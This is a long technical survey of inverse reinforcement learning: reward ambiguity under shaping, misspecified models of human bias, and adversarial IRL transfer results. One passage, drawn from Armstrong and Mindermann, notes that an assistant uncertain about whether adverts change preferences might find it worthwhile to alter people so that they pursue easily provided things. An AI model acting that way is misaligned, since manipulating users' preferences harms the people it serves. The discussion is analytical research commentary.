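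None of this contradicts the theorems. The algorithm can distinguish temptation from taste because it rules out most of the alternatives in advance. It assumes that utility comes from the restaurants and, in the test with the long way round, that the two doughnut shops are identical. Someone who enjoys long walks would have taken the same route as the sophisticated walker. The comparison with human judges is also limited because they had no access to a true answer. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority for future work.

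A rough model of impatience can still be much better than none. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated two types of short-sighted demonstrator, one with a low discount factor and one that planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. An observer who assumed the wrong type of short-sightedness still inferred the reward significantly better than one who assumed ordinary Boltzmann-rational behaviour. This result is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems, but it comes from random environments in which the observer had only 64 candidate rewards. Each was a set of values for leaving three particular states, which left little room for shaped alternatives.

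Economists have tried to measure this kind of impatience directly. Abbring and colleagues study a common two-parameter approximation to hyperbolic discounting. A present-bias factor reduces the weight of everything in the future once, and an ordinary discount factor reduces it again for each step of delay. Assuming that people foresee their own present bias, they show that two exclusion restrictions narrow the parameters to a finite number of possible pairs. But in simulations, choices gave a precise estimate only of the product of the two parameters, so a person with strong present bias and a patient long-term view looked much like one who is moderately impatient throughout.

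They suggest looking for preference reversals instead, or for people who pay to restrict their own future options. Locking savings away brings no immediate benefit, so it makes little sense for someone who expects to agree with their own later choices. Taking the long way round to avoid the doughnut shop is a similar choice. It too counts as evidence only if we assume that the person doesn't enjoy the restriction, or the walk, for its own sake.

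### Is impatience a value or a mistake?

Whether a change of discounting matters depends partly on why the observer would want to change it. The observer should keep the person's discounting if impatience is one of the things the person values, but if the impatience is a mistake, the observer should infer the reward and then plan without the impatience.

Evans and colleagues treat hyperbolic discounting as a bias. They give the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A model that predicts this person's behaviour well might still fail to identify what they value. On this view, the values of 30 for being fit and −16 for exercising describe what someone deciding whether to exercise cares about, and the discounting only describes how they fail to act on it, so an adviser should recommend the gym.

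On the other view, how much someone cares about next year compared with today is a preference like any other. Economists call it a time preference and estimate it alongside the person's utility function. An adviser who changes a client's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 replaces the client's trade-offs with the adviser's own, and the client may reasonably object.

The second view is more convincing for exponential discounters. They never abandon a plan merely because time has passed, so nothing in their behaviour suggests that their impatience is a mistake. This view also requires less from the data, because an observer who knows the discount factor and keeps it can recover the full policy ordering from a noisy demonstrator, as long as the dynamics stay the same.

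For hyperbolic discounters, respecting the person's impatience doesn't settle what to do, because the person wants to exercise while at home but no longer wants to at the gym door. There is some reason to favor the preference at home, since the person will also be glad to have exercised afterwards, when only the benefits remain, and the reluctance lasts only for the moment at the door. But that is when the person has to make the effort, and it isn't obvious that their preferences at other times should override the one they have then.

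Treating the impatience as a mistake would resolve the conflict, but the adviser would have to know a part of the reward that behaviour doesn't reveal, which is that this person wants to be fit and doesn't merely like buying memberships. The adviser might learn that by asking, or from the person's regrets, but not from watching them buy a membership and go home.

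## When the demonstrator is not optimal

Potential-based shaping leaves advantages unchanged, so it doesn't change how Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy (MCE) demonstrators behave, even though they aren't optimal. An observer who models their noise correctly can still recover the policy ordering, as long as the dynamics and discounting stay the same.

People also make systematic mistakes, such as planning only a few steps ahead or sticking to a habit that no longer suits them. If the observer treats such a person as optimal, or as optimal with some noise, the inferred reward may not be a shaped version of the true one. Researchers call this misspecification, a mismatch between what the inference method assumes and how the data arose.

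### A planner who looks one step ahead

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a person has two options. Action a gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. Action b gives 0 and leads to a state where the only action gives 10 and ends the episode. Taking b is worth 0.9·10 = 9, which is 6 more than taking a. But this person compares only the next rewards, 3 and 0, and takes a.

An observer who knows the immediate rewards and assumes that the person acts optimally concludes that b can't be worth more than a. If the later reward is X, then 0.9X is at most 3, so X is below 3.34. No shaping of the true reward produces this inferred reward, because b leads a by 6 under every shaped version but never leads under the inferred one. The observer would therefore choose the wrong action even in the environment where they watched the person.

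The error is worse if the observer assumes some noise. Suppose the person applies the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 to the next reward only, and so takes action a 95% of the time, which gives log-odds of 3 in favour of a. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator sets 3 − 0.9X equal to 3 and finds X = 0, as if the person didn't care about the later reward.

Shaping can also change what this planner does, for example if the state after b has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of zero.

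| | Action a | Action b, now | Action b, next | Long-run value of b | One-step planner takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 3 | 0 | 10 | 9 | a |
| Shaped reward | 3 | 0 + 0.9·10 = 9 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 9 | b |

An optimal agent takes b under both rewards, but the one-step planner switches from a to b. An observer who knew how this person plans could therefore distinguish two rewards that lead to the same optimal behaviour. This is also true for the person who works for money and then buys something. If the reward comes with the purchase, working and resting both give an immediate reward of 0, and a one-step planner with β = 1 works half the time. If the reward comes on payday, working immediately gives 9, and the planner almost always works.

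Short-sighted behaviour can also hide how large a later reward is. The person who takes action a would do the same if the later reward were 10,000, because they never consider it. An observer with the right model of the person would leave X undetermined, whereas an observer with the wrong model would reach a definite but mistaken answer.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a planner looks only h steps ahead, shaping leaves a potential at the horizon, weighted by γʰ. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 10 counts for 9 if the horizon is one step away, 3.5 if it is ten steps away and 0.05 if it is fifty. A planner who also estimates the value beyond the horizon can avoid this effect if shaping lowers the estimate by Φ, as it lowers the true value.

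### Which wrong models are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to find every error in the behavioural model that an observer can afford. Let f be the model the observer assumes, and g the process that really turns the demonstrator's reward into behaviour. With unlimited data, the observer finds a reward R_H for which

f(R_H) = g(R∗)

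The model f tolerates g if R_H always has the same policy ordering as the true reward R∗. Under a weaker standard, R_H only needs to have the same optimal policies as R∗.

Their central lemma applies when the assumed model f would meet the chosen standard if it were correct. In that case, f tolerates the demonstrator's actual behavior g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some transformation t that preserves what the observer wants to know. This means the demonstrator has to behave as the assumed model would with an equivalent reward.

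For a Boltzmann-rational model, multiplying the reward by a positive constant is the only transformation that preserves the policy ordering but changes the behaviour. It has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant, so a mistaken β is the only error under which the model still recovers the policy ordering. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in Theorem 57, and prove the same result for MCE and its weight α in Theorem 59.

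The parameter β may depend on the reward, so a person can be more careful when they care more, but it has to be the same in every state. Suppose the gate's reward is 7 and there are no roadworks, so home is worth 5.5, the street is worth 4, and the lane is worth 1 less than the gate. The walker is half asleep at home, with β = 1, and alert in the park, with β = 4. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout infers that the lane is worth 4 less than the gate. The walk through the park and down the lane has a true return of 5, but this observer values it at 5.5 − ½·4 = 3.5, which is less than the street's 4.

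The observer still identifies the best walk correctly. By Theorem 56, an observer who models the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational identifies the right optimal policies exactly when the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This condition covers a wide range of human error, including the sleepy walker's, but it excludes the one-step planner, who most often takes the wrong action.

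It also excludes maximum causal entropy (MCE) demonstrators. If the street's reward in the original town is raised from 0 to 1.2, the street is worth 5.2 and the path 5. An MCE walker with α = 1 values the path at 5.35, because the park has two good exits, and takes it on 54% of mornings. An observer who assumes the walker is Boltzmann-rational wrongly concludes that the path is better. Confusing these two standard noisy models, which look similar, can therefore give the wrong optimal policy.

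The optimality model tolerates no error (Theorem 58). For it to recover the right optimal actions, R_H and R∗ must have the same optimal actions. The model then predicts the same behaviour for both rewards, so the demonstrator must have been optimal. Even when the model is correct, it is too ambiguous to recover the policy ordering.

Scale has this special role because any nontrivial model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward must respond to the reward's scale somewhere. If it didn't, R, R/10, R/100 and so on would all give the same behaviour. These rewards approach zero, so by continuity every reward would give the behaviour of someone with no preferences. Skalse and Abate expect many other models to tolerate errors of scale too.

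*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a measure of how far an entropy-based demonstrator seems to fall short of optimal when the observer misjudges how random they are. A demonstrator who is 10% less random than the observer assumes looks like one whose reward weights are all 10% larger. Under the observer's version of the objective, the shortfall grows at most with the square of this relative error, so the limit for a 10% error is a hundredth of the limit for a 100% error. But scale does matter when an observer adds up the inferred rewards of several people, because whoever chooses most consistently would seem to care most and would get too much weight.

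### Small errors in the observed behaviour

Even an observer with the right model has to estimate the demonstrator's policy from a limited number of choices, so the estimate will be slightly off. Skalse and Abate show (Theorem 71) that a small error in the policy guarantees a small error in the reward exactly when rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart.

By Theorem 72, no continuous behavioural model meets this condition if we measure the difference between rewards by the STARC distance and the difference between policies by an ordinary distance between probabilities. For any δ > 0, some pair of rewards is almost the maximum distance of 1 apart but produces policies less than δ apart.

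Preferences are hard to infer when the demonstrator is nearly indifferent. If two actions are worth 0.01 and 0, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes the first 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% if the values are swapped. An observer would need about 160,000 choices to be reasonably sure which action the person prefers.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero. They think such rewards are unlikely to describe a real agent or to be produced by a learning algorithm, and suggest considering only rewards above some minimum size. The person also loses very little, measured by their own reward, when a near-zero reward is mistaken for its opposite. A STARC distance can't reflect how small this loss is because it ignores scale.

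Requiring a minimum reward size isn't enough on its own. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove a version of the theorem that still holds when every candidate reward has the same fixed size. For example, if both actions end the episode, a potential of 5 in the starting state turns the rewards of 0.01 and 0 into −4.99 and −5. Both are now far from zero, but the person is as indifferent between the actions as before. The minimum would have to apply to what remains of the reward after removing shaping and redistribution.

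Very consistent demonstrators cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the path is best, the street is 10 worse and the bus 20 worse. With β = 1, the walker takes the path on more than 99.99% of mornings. Swapping the values of the street and the bus reverses their ranking but changes each frequency by less than 0.005 percentage points. An observer with a modest amount of data learns most from someone between these extremes, who clearly prefers some actions but often takes the others.

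### A more hopeful bound

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes the reward by a list of parameters θ. It measures the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model predicts the person's choices perfectly and grows as the predictions get worse.

Hong and colleagues' first result is also negative. When actions are continuous, then for any dataset and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but from whom the observer infers θ with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The person follows the assumed model unless θ is below 0.001, in which case numbers in a tiny interval around the one the observer saw become a billion times more likely.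 The interval can be so narrow that overall behaviour barely changes. The observed number is then overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001, but an observer who relies on the assumed model will miss it. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the bias has to occur exactly at the observed data.

Under two further assumptions, they prove that the expected squared error in θ is at most

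(2/c) · (average KL divergence between the person's choices and the model)

The first assumption is that only one θ fits the data best. The second is strong log-concavity, which roughly means the log-probability of each choice curves downwards by at least c in every direction as θ changes. So once raising a parameter has made an action less likely to be chosen, raising the parameter further can't make the action more likely again.

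Shaping conflicts with both assumptions. If two settings of θ differ only by shaping, they give every choice the same probability. Strong log-concavity would then require every choice to be more probable at the midpoint between them, which is impossible because probabilities sum to 1. The bound therefore helps only an observer who has already ruled out shaped alternatives. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they set ambiguity aside. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems don't have a unique best fit, that log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that rewards that rank policies in opposite orders can have parameters that are close together.

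The bound can also be too loose to use. For an observer with the wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the average divergence is at most

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, this comes to about 8.9. For comparison, a person who always takes the same action has a divergence of only log 4, or about 1.4, from a model that predicts random choice.

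In their experiments, however, small divergences never produced large errors, and the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The experiments used three small grid worlds, where a simulated demonstrator could head for a goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer place worth 1. The demonstrator's moves went wrong 30% of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated that risk, and others were short-sighted.

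Hong and colleagues then collected data from 10 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players generally didn't allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then changed the observer's model of the player in steps from near-optimal towards this policy. As they did so, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate.

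This is good evidence that better models of people give better estimates when the observer already knows what kind of goal the person has. In each experiment the observer had to infer only one number, either the value of a goal or the position of a pad, so the possible answers did not include shaped versions of the same reward.

### Values or mistakes?

An observer who doesn't trust any ready-made model of how a person plans might try to learn one from the same behaviour used to infer the person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't determine both how the person plans and what they value.

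They call the rule that turns a reward into behaviour a planner, p. A person is then a pair (p, R), and the observer sees only the policy π = p(R). Every reward belongs to some pair that fits, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns π. For the person who takes a rather than b, all of these explanations fit:

- They look one step ahead, and the later reward is 10.
- They plan perfectly, and the later reward is below 3.34.
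- They take a out of habit, and every reward is zero.
- They look one step ahead and choose the worst option they see. Every reward is the negative of the true one, so a gives −3 now and b gives 0.

The last pair negates both the planner and the reward of the first. Negating both never changes behaviour, so we cannot rule out from behaviour alone that a person hates everything they seem to pursue and is consistently bad at avoiding it.

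Watching the person in more environments may not help, since π can already include what they would do in every situation. The possible loss is also large. For any reward R, a policy's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the difference between the best and worst returns, so at least one of them is half that difference or more. If neither reward can be ruled out, any policy could lose that much.

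Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest hypothesis, as scientists usually do when several fit equally well, doesn't help either. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue in four steps.

1. Applying p to R gives π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself.
2. A few lines of code turn π into a planner that always returns π, to go with a reward of zero. A few lines also give a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, to go with a planner that just takes the highest immediate reward. These empty explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
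3. Two minus signs turn the true pair into its negation, so the two are about equally simple.
4. The pair that people would find reasonable is probably more complex, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

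The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, and that the same person may change their mind when someone rephrases the question.

The conjecture could be false. The shortest description of a chess program's moves is probably its search procedure and its rule for scoring positions, which is the kind of pair an observer would want. If people are like that, simplicity favours the reasonable explanation, but the empty ones are only a few lines longer and the negated pair is only two minus signs longer.

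Armstrong and Mindermann also apply the argument to manipulation. Suppose someone sees a manipulative advert and buys the product. They may be rational and now want the product, or the advert may have made them act against their unchanged preferences. Both explanations predict the purchase. An assistant that gave even a small probability to the first explanation might find it worthwhile to change people so that they pursue things that are easy to provide.

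### Assumptions that could break the tie

People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others want and how they make mistakes. They call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) propose three assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. The first is that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This makes it harder to explain each choice by a separate quirk, but it doesn't exclude the negated pair (a planner that minimises reward, combined with the reward −R), because someone who maximises R in a hundred mazes also minimises −R in all of them.

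The second assumption is that the person is close to optimal. This excludes the negated pair, but it favours the wrong explanation of the one-step planner's behaviour, because a perfect planner with a later reward below 3.34 is closer to optimal than a short-sighted planner with a later reward of 10.

The third, which can replace the second, is that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks and can learn their biases there. Suppose the observer knows that the person wants money and sees them take 3 now when they could have had 10 by waiting one step. The observer learns that the person is short-sighted and can allow for it when the person chooses between things of unknown value. This is the most convincing of the three, but it works only if the person is equally short-sighted in both cases, and Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks.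 The observer also needs some way of knowing the first reward. Chan and colleagues raise the same difficulty about experiments on real people, where a researcher who is wrong about the subjects' biases will also be wrong about the rewards used to check the method.

A different reply is to look for evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only an unlikely pair of tens could beat, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. In this hand, one reward is the negative of the other.

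If Alice were a computer program, her code could settle the matter. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both make the same move here, but for opposite reasons. The code would be new evidence, but using it requires assuming that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that. For a human Alice, the observer would have to find and interpret the equivalent in her brain. Observing Alice when she knows Bob's cards would also help, though Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret such behaviour.

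### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a person's biases. They simulated demonstrators on a grid with good and bad locations. Some discounted hyperbolically, some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and others looked only a few steps ahead. The network contained an approximate planning procedure with adjustable parameters. In one version, it first learned the demonstrator's planner from tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in new tasks. In the other, it learned the planner and the rewards together while keeping the planner close to optimal.

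Learning the demonstrator's planner could recover rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit of flexibility, even when some rewards were known. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. Shah and colleagues expected the approach to improve with better networks, and in the meantime recommended combining data with what psychologists already know about biases.

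Chan and colleagues used environments small enough for exact planning. They created 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and simulated eight departures from perfect planning, including short-sightedness, noise, optimism and loss aversion. The observer saw sequences of 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated the probability of each reward by Bayes' rule.

Treating a systematically biased person as Boltzmann-rational sometimes gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial probabilities. In a grid world, for example, a short-sighted demonstrator went to a small reward nearby because a larger one was beyond their horizon. An observer that assumed Boltzmann rationality concluded that the nearby reward couldn't be much smaller than the distant one. Assuming the right type of bias often gave much better results, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

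When the observer knew the bias exactly, many biased demonstrators were more informative than a perfect planner. With 30 steps of data, this was true of every bias except loss aversion when each was set to its most informative strength. Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. They varied how many steps ahead the driver planned, and the observer knew that number.

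| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Cosine similarity to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

The log loss is higher when the observer gave less probability to the true reward. Guessing blindly among the four rewards gives a loss of log 4, or 1.386. The loss for the driver who planned seven steps ahead is close to that, so the observer learned almost nothing from this driver, who merged between two other cars under all four rewards. Drivers with shorter horizons also merged there, except that those who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake. The last column comes from a second inference method and equals 1 when the estimated weights are in the right proportions.

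These results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues. Chan and colleagues included strong biases, which take the person's behaviour far from the assumed model, whereas Hong and colleagues' reassuring results are for small divergences. Someone observing real people usually doesn't know which case applies.

Kim and colleagues fitted a model of limited foresight to data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated motorway. Their method learns a single reward for everyone and a separate policy for each of four planning depths, then estimates from the current state how far ahead the person is looking. They allow no shaping term in the learned reward, because shaping would leave a potential term at the horizon of each planning depth.

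The method correctly predicted 64.7% of people's actions in unseen episodes of the crossing task, compared with 54.9% for the standard adversarial method of Fu and colleagues. In the overtaking task, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. The estimated planning depths also correlated with how anxious or impulsive people said they were, which suggests that the estimates capture something real about the person. But nobody knows the true rewards of these drivers and pedestrians, so better prediction doesn't show that the inferred reward is closer to what they want. The learned reward was consistent with the one from the standard method, so the main gain seems to be a better account of how people plan.

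Other recent work does not assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. Hong and colleagues simulated *Lunar Lander* players at different stages of training and found that the reward error again grew more slowly than the divergence. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning, without assuming that they are noisily optimal or always choose what currently looks best to them.

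Sometimes the demonstrator only appears to make mistakes. A doctor may choose a treatment because of something they noticed at the bedside but didn't record. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a nearly optimal decision can then look poor to someone who sees only the records. They developed an algorithm that estimates how much information might be missing, and tested it on navigation tasks, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care data. An observer who overlooks the possibility of missing information may wrongly conclude that the doctor is biased or has a strange preference for the treatment itself.

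## Restricting the rewards that may be inferred

The failures so far arise because too many rewards fit the same behaviour. The most direct remedy is to rule out most of them before looking at any data. If no two of the remaining candidates differ only by a shaping term, the demonstrations may be enough to identify one. This works only if the true reward is among the candidates, and the observer often can't tell from behaviour whether it is.

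### Learning the reward and the shaping separately

Fu and colleagues tried this in 2017 with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, usually shortened to AIRL. The simplest version of their method learns the advantage function. The full version learns a function with two parts:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The function g is meant to recover the reward, while h absorbs the shaping. The important restriction is that g depends only on the state.

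Training alternates between a classifier and a learner with policy π. The classifier estimates the probability that a transition came from the demonstrator and not from the learner:

D(s, a, s') = exp f(s, a, s') / (exp f(s, a, s') + π(a | s))

Training adjusts g and h to make D high for the demonstrator's transitions and low for the learner's. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s), so the learner maximises f plus an entropy bonus, like an MCE demonstrator with α = 1. If the learner behaves exactly like the demonstrator, the best classifier outputs D = ½ everywhere, so f = log π(a | s), which is the demonstrator's soft advantage.

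Now suppose the environment is deterministic and the true reward r(s) also depends on the state alone. The soft advantage is then r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), where V is the soft value. Setting this equal to f and rearranging gives

[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s') − h(s')]

The left side depends only on s and the right side only on s', so V − h must have the same value in every state that can follow s. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, which they call the decomposability condition, then V − h is constant everywhere and g equals r up to a constant.

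The condition is stricter than it looks. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the example of a grid where every action moves the agent to a neighbouring square. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, every move changes the colour of the agent's square, so no link joins the two colours. With γ = 0.9, we could subtract 10 from the reward of every white square and add 9 to every black one. From a white square, the changes add up to −10 + 0.9·9 − 0.81·10 + … = −10 on every route, and from a black square they add up to 0, so the agent's behaviour would not change. But if the agent could later stay put, it would earn an extra 9 per step under the altered reward by staying on a black square. Had that option existed during the demonstrations, it would have linked the colours and removed the ambiguity.

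Cao and colleagues proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that the linking condition is necessary as well as sufficient for recovering a state-only reward up to a constant. How often the condition holds is less clear. Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments satisfy it, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard simulated robots and Atari games do.

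Even the leftover constant can cause problems when episodes end. It is harmless if the agent keeps receiving it after the end, but Gleave and Toyer warn that many implementations treat the reward after that point as zero. A positive constant then gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode. In one benchmark, a simulated hopping robot, a fixed reward for every step before the robot falls is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour, so a good score on it is weak evidence of the learned reward's quality.

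### How well the rewards transferred

In the random environments with 16 states, the state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. Under new transition probabilities, a policy optimised for this recovered reward did as well as one optimised for the true reward, while a policy optimised for the state-action version's reward did little better than chance. In the maze with the moved wall, only policies optimised for the state-only version's reward consistently found the new route.

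Fu and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs.

| Method on the disabled ant | Mean score over 5 runs |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Earlier adversarial method, state-only reward | −43.4 |
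| Policy copied from the intact ant | −58.8 |

This is a success compared with the other methods, though the score is well under half of what was achieved with the true reward. The restriction also lowered performance when the environment stayed the same between training and testing. On a simulated running "cheetah", AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. One possible reason is that the standard reward for this task penalises large motor commands, which a function of the state alone can't express.

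The deterministic theorem doesn't cover the random environments, but a general condition in Kang's (2026) *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* explains why the method worked there. The condition is that only constant potentials produce a shaping term that doesn't depend on the action. With 16 states and 4 actions, this gives 48 equations in 16 potential values, and random transition probabilities almost always leave only constant solutions.

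When transitions are random, linked states are not enough to make a state-only reward recoverable. Suppose every action leads to every state with equal probability. All states are linked, since one step can lead anywhere, but the choice of action has no effect on which state comes next. An MCE demonstrator would therefore act at random under every state-only reward, and the observer would learn nothing about the reward. Theorem 5.1 of Fu and colleagues is too broad because it covers any dynamics with linked states. Gleave and Toyer's version also requires the dynamics to be deterministic.

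Later researchers often found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace some of these failures to the algorithm that trains the learner. Rewards learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), whose basic objective has no entropy bonus, transferred well, while those learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds one, transferred badly, even though SAC made the learner a better imitator. Learning the reward with PPO and then using SAC to train a new policy in the changed environment worked best. In three maze transfers and two with ants, one of which had legs twice as long, this performed nearly as well as training on the true reward.

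They argue that SAC leaves a term in the reward that depends on the demonstrator's policy, and so on the old dynamics. But they derive that term for a demonstrator who maximises return without an entropy bonus. For an MCE demonstrator, which AIRL assumes, the model would include the bonus and the term would cancel. So the problem seems to be a mismatch between the demonstrator and the behavioural model. They also propose replacing the linking condition with a condition on the rank of a transition matrix, but the environment where every action can lead to any state also meets that condition.

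Kang draws the stricter conclusion that AIRL recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the data cover enough linked states, and training reaches the exact point where the classifier can't tell the learner's policy from the demonstrator's. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. The classifier adds no information, since at best it recovers the demonstrator's choice probabilities, which the observer could have estimated directly.

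### Must a transferable reward depend only on the state?

Theorem 5.2 of Fu and colleagues states that if the true reward depends only on the state, then so does any learned reward r'(s, a, s') that gives the right optimal policies under all dynamics. Potential-based shaping over full transitions is a counterexample, because it makes the reward depend on s' without changing the optimal policies under any dynamics. Theorem 4.2 in Gleave and Toyer's primer confirms this for MCE policies. The proof in Fu and colleagues' appendix rules out only one state-action reward, not every reward that depends on a or s'. Ni and colleagues nevertheless repeated the theorem in *f-IRL* (2020) and referred readers to the original proof.

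A narrower theorem is true. If the demonstrator's reward is state-only, then a learned reward that depends only on state and action must also be state-only to work under all dynamics. This is because, under some dynamics, every action in a state leads to the same next state. An MCE demonstrator with a state-only reward then has no reason to prefer any action and chooses at random, and the learned reward produces this behaviour only if it is the same for every action. A reward over full transitions can work under all dynamics without being state-only. However, the demonstrations rarely determine such a reward, so learning a state-only reward may still be the practical choice when the demonstrator's reward is state-only.

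### Promises and consent

The assumption may not be true of people. The MCE walker with α = 1 takes the path on 79% of mornings and leaves the park equally often by the lane and by the gate. An observer who assigns one reward to each place would infer that being at the café is worth 0, because the gate leads straight to the office, where the walk ends, and the walker takes the lane just as often. To explain the 79%, the observer would then infer that being in the park is worth 2.

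This reward fits the walks perfectly, but the walker's actual reward is 2 for taking the path and 0 when a diversion sends them into the park. During the roadworks, the observer would expect the walker to take the path on 66% of mornings, because the street now leads to the park half the time, but the walker would actually take it on 84%.

In a larger environment, the observer might have detected the mistake from the data. With 10 states and 4 actions, a noisy policy has 30 independent probabilities, and a state-only reward has only 10 values that can be adjusted to fit them. If no state-only reward fits, the observer should drop the assumption. The walker's town is too small for this check because the observer can choose three reward values to fit only two frequencies.

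Many human values concern what someone does, or how an outcome comes about. A surgeon may insist on asking for consent even though the operation leaves the patient in the same physical condition with or without it. If an observer's states record only the patient's health and who is in the room, the observer would have to attribute the asking to something else, perhaps a liking for conversation. A machine that optimised the inferred reward might chat with the patient and operate without permission.

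The usual reply is to add the missing facts to the state, such as whether the patient consented or whether someone has made a promise. This lets a state-only reward express almost any value, but it also breaks the links that made the reward identifiable. Suppose someone can choose whether to make a promise and, after making one, whether to keep it. With γ = 0.9, these two state-only rewards produce the same behaviour.

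| | Having promised | Having kept the promise | Having broken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Second person | −4.5 | 5 | 0 |

The first person feels guilty about breaking promises. The second dislikes being bound by a promise, takes pride in keeping it and feels no guilt. Making a promise and keeping it is worth 0 to both (for the second person, −4.5 + 0.9·5 = 0), and making a promise and breaking it is worth −4.5 to both. The two rewards differ by a potential of −5 in the last two states. Those states are linked to each other but not to the rest, because only someone who has promised can reach them.

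If the state records the whole history, every state has exactly one predecessor. The only linked states are then alternative continuations of the same history, so the restriction removes almost none of the shaping ambiguity. If the state records too little, it leaves out things the person may care about. An observer therefore has to choose which parts of the history to record.

### Fixing one reward, or preferring few

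Declaring one option's reward in every state, as economists do, also fixes the potential. Kang's example is a study of bus maintenance in which the reward for replacing the engine was known. From the declared rewards, the observer can work out the value of every state and then all the other rewards. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction because, for any behaviour the model can produce, some reward consistent with the declaration fits it.

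Even so, the restriction affects what we conclude about a person's values. In the example of working for money, suppose we assume that resting and waiting are worth 0. The only reward that fits is then 10 for the purchase and 0 for everything else. We can now conclude that the person values the purchase rather than being paid, but only because we assumed that holding money is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

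A looser idea is to prefer sparse rewards, which are nonzero on few transitions. Skalse and Abate note in the appendices to their 2024 paper that no two rewards that each reward a single transition differ by potential shaping. Their negative results about changing the discount factor therefore don't apply to an observer who considers only such rewards. In the money example, preferring sparse rewards again selects a reward of 10 for the purchase, because every shaped alternative has more nonzero entries.

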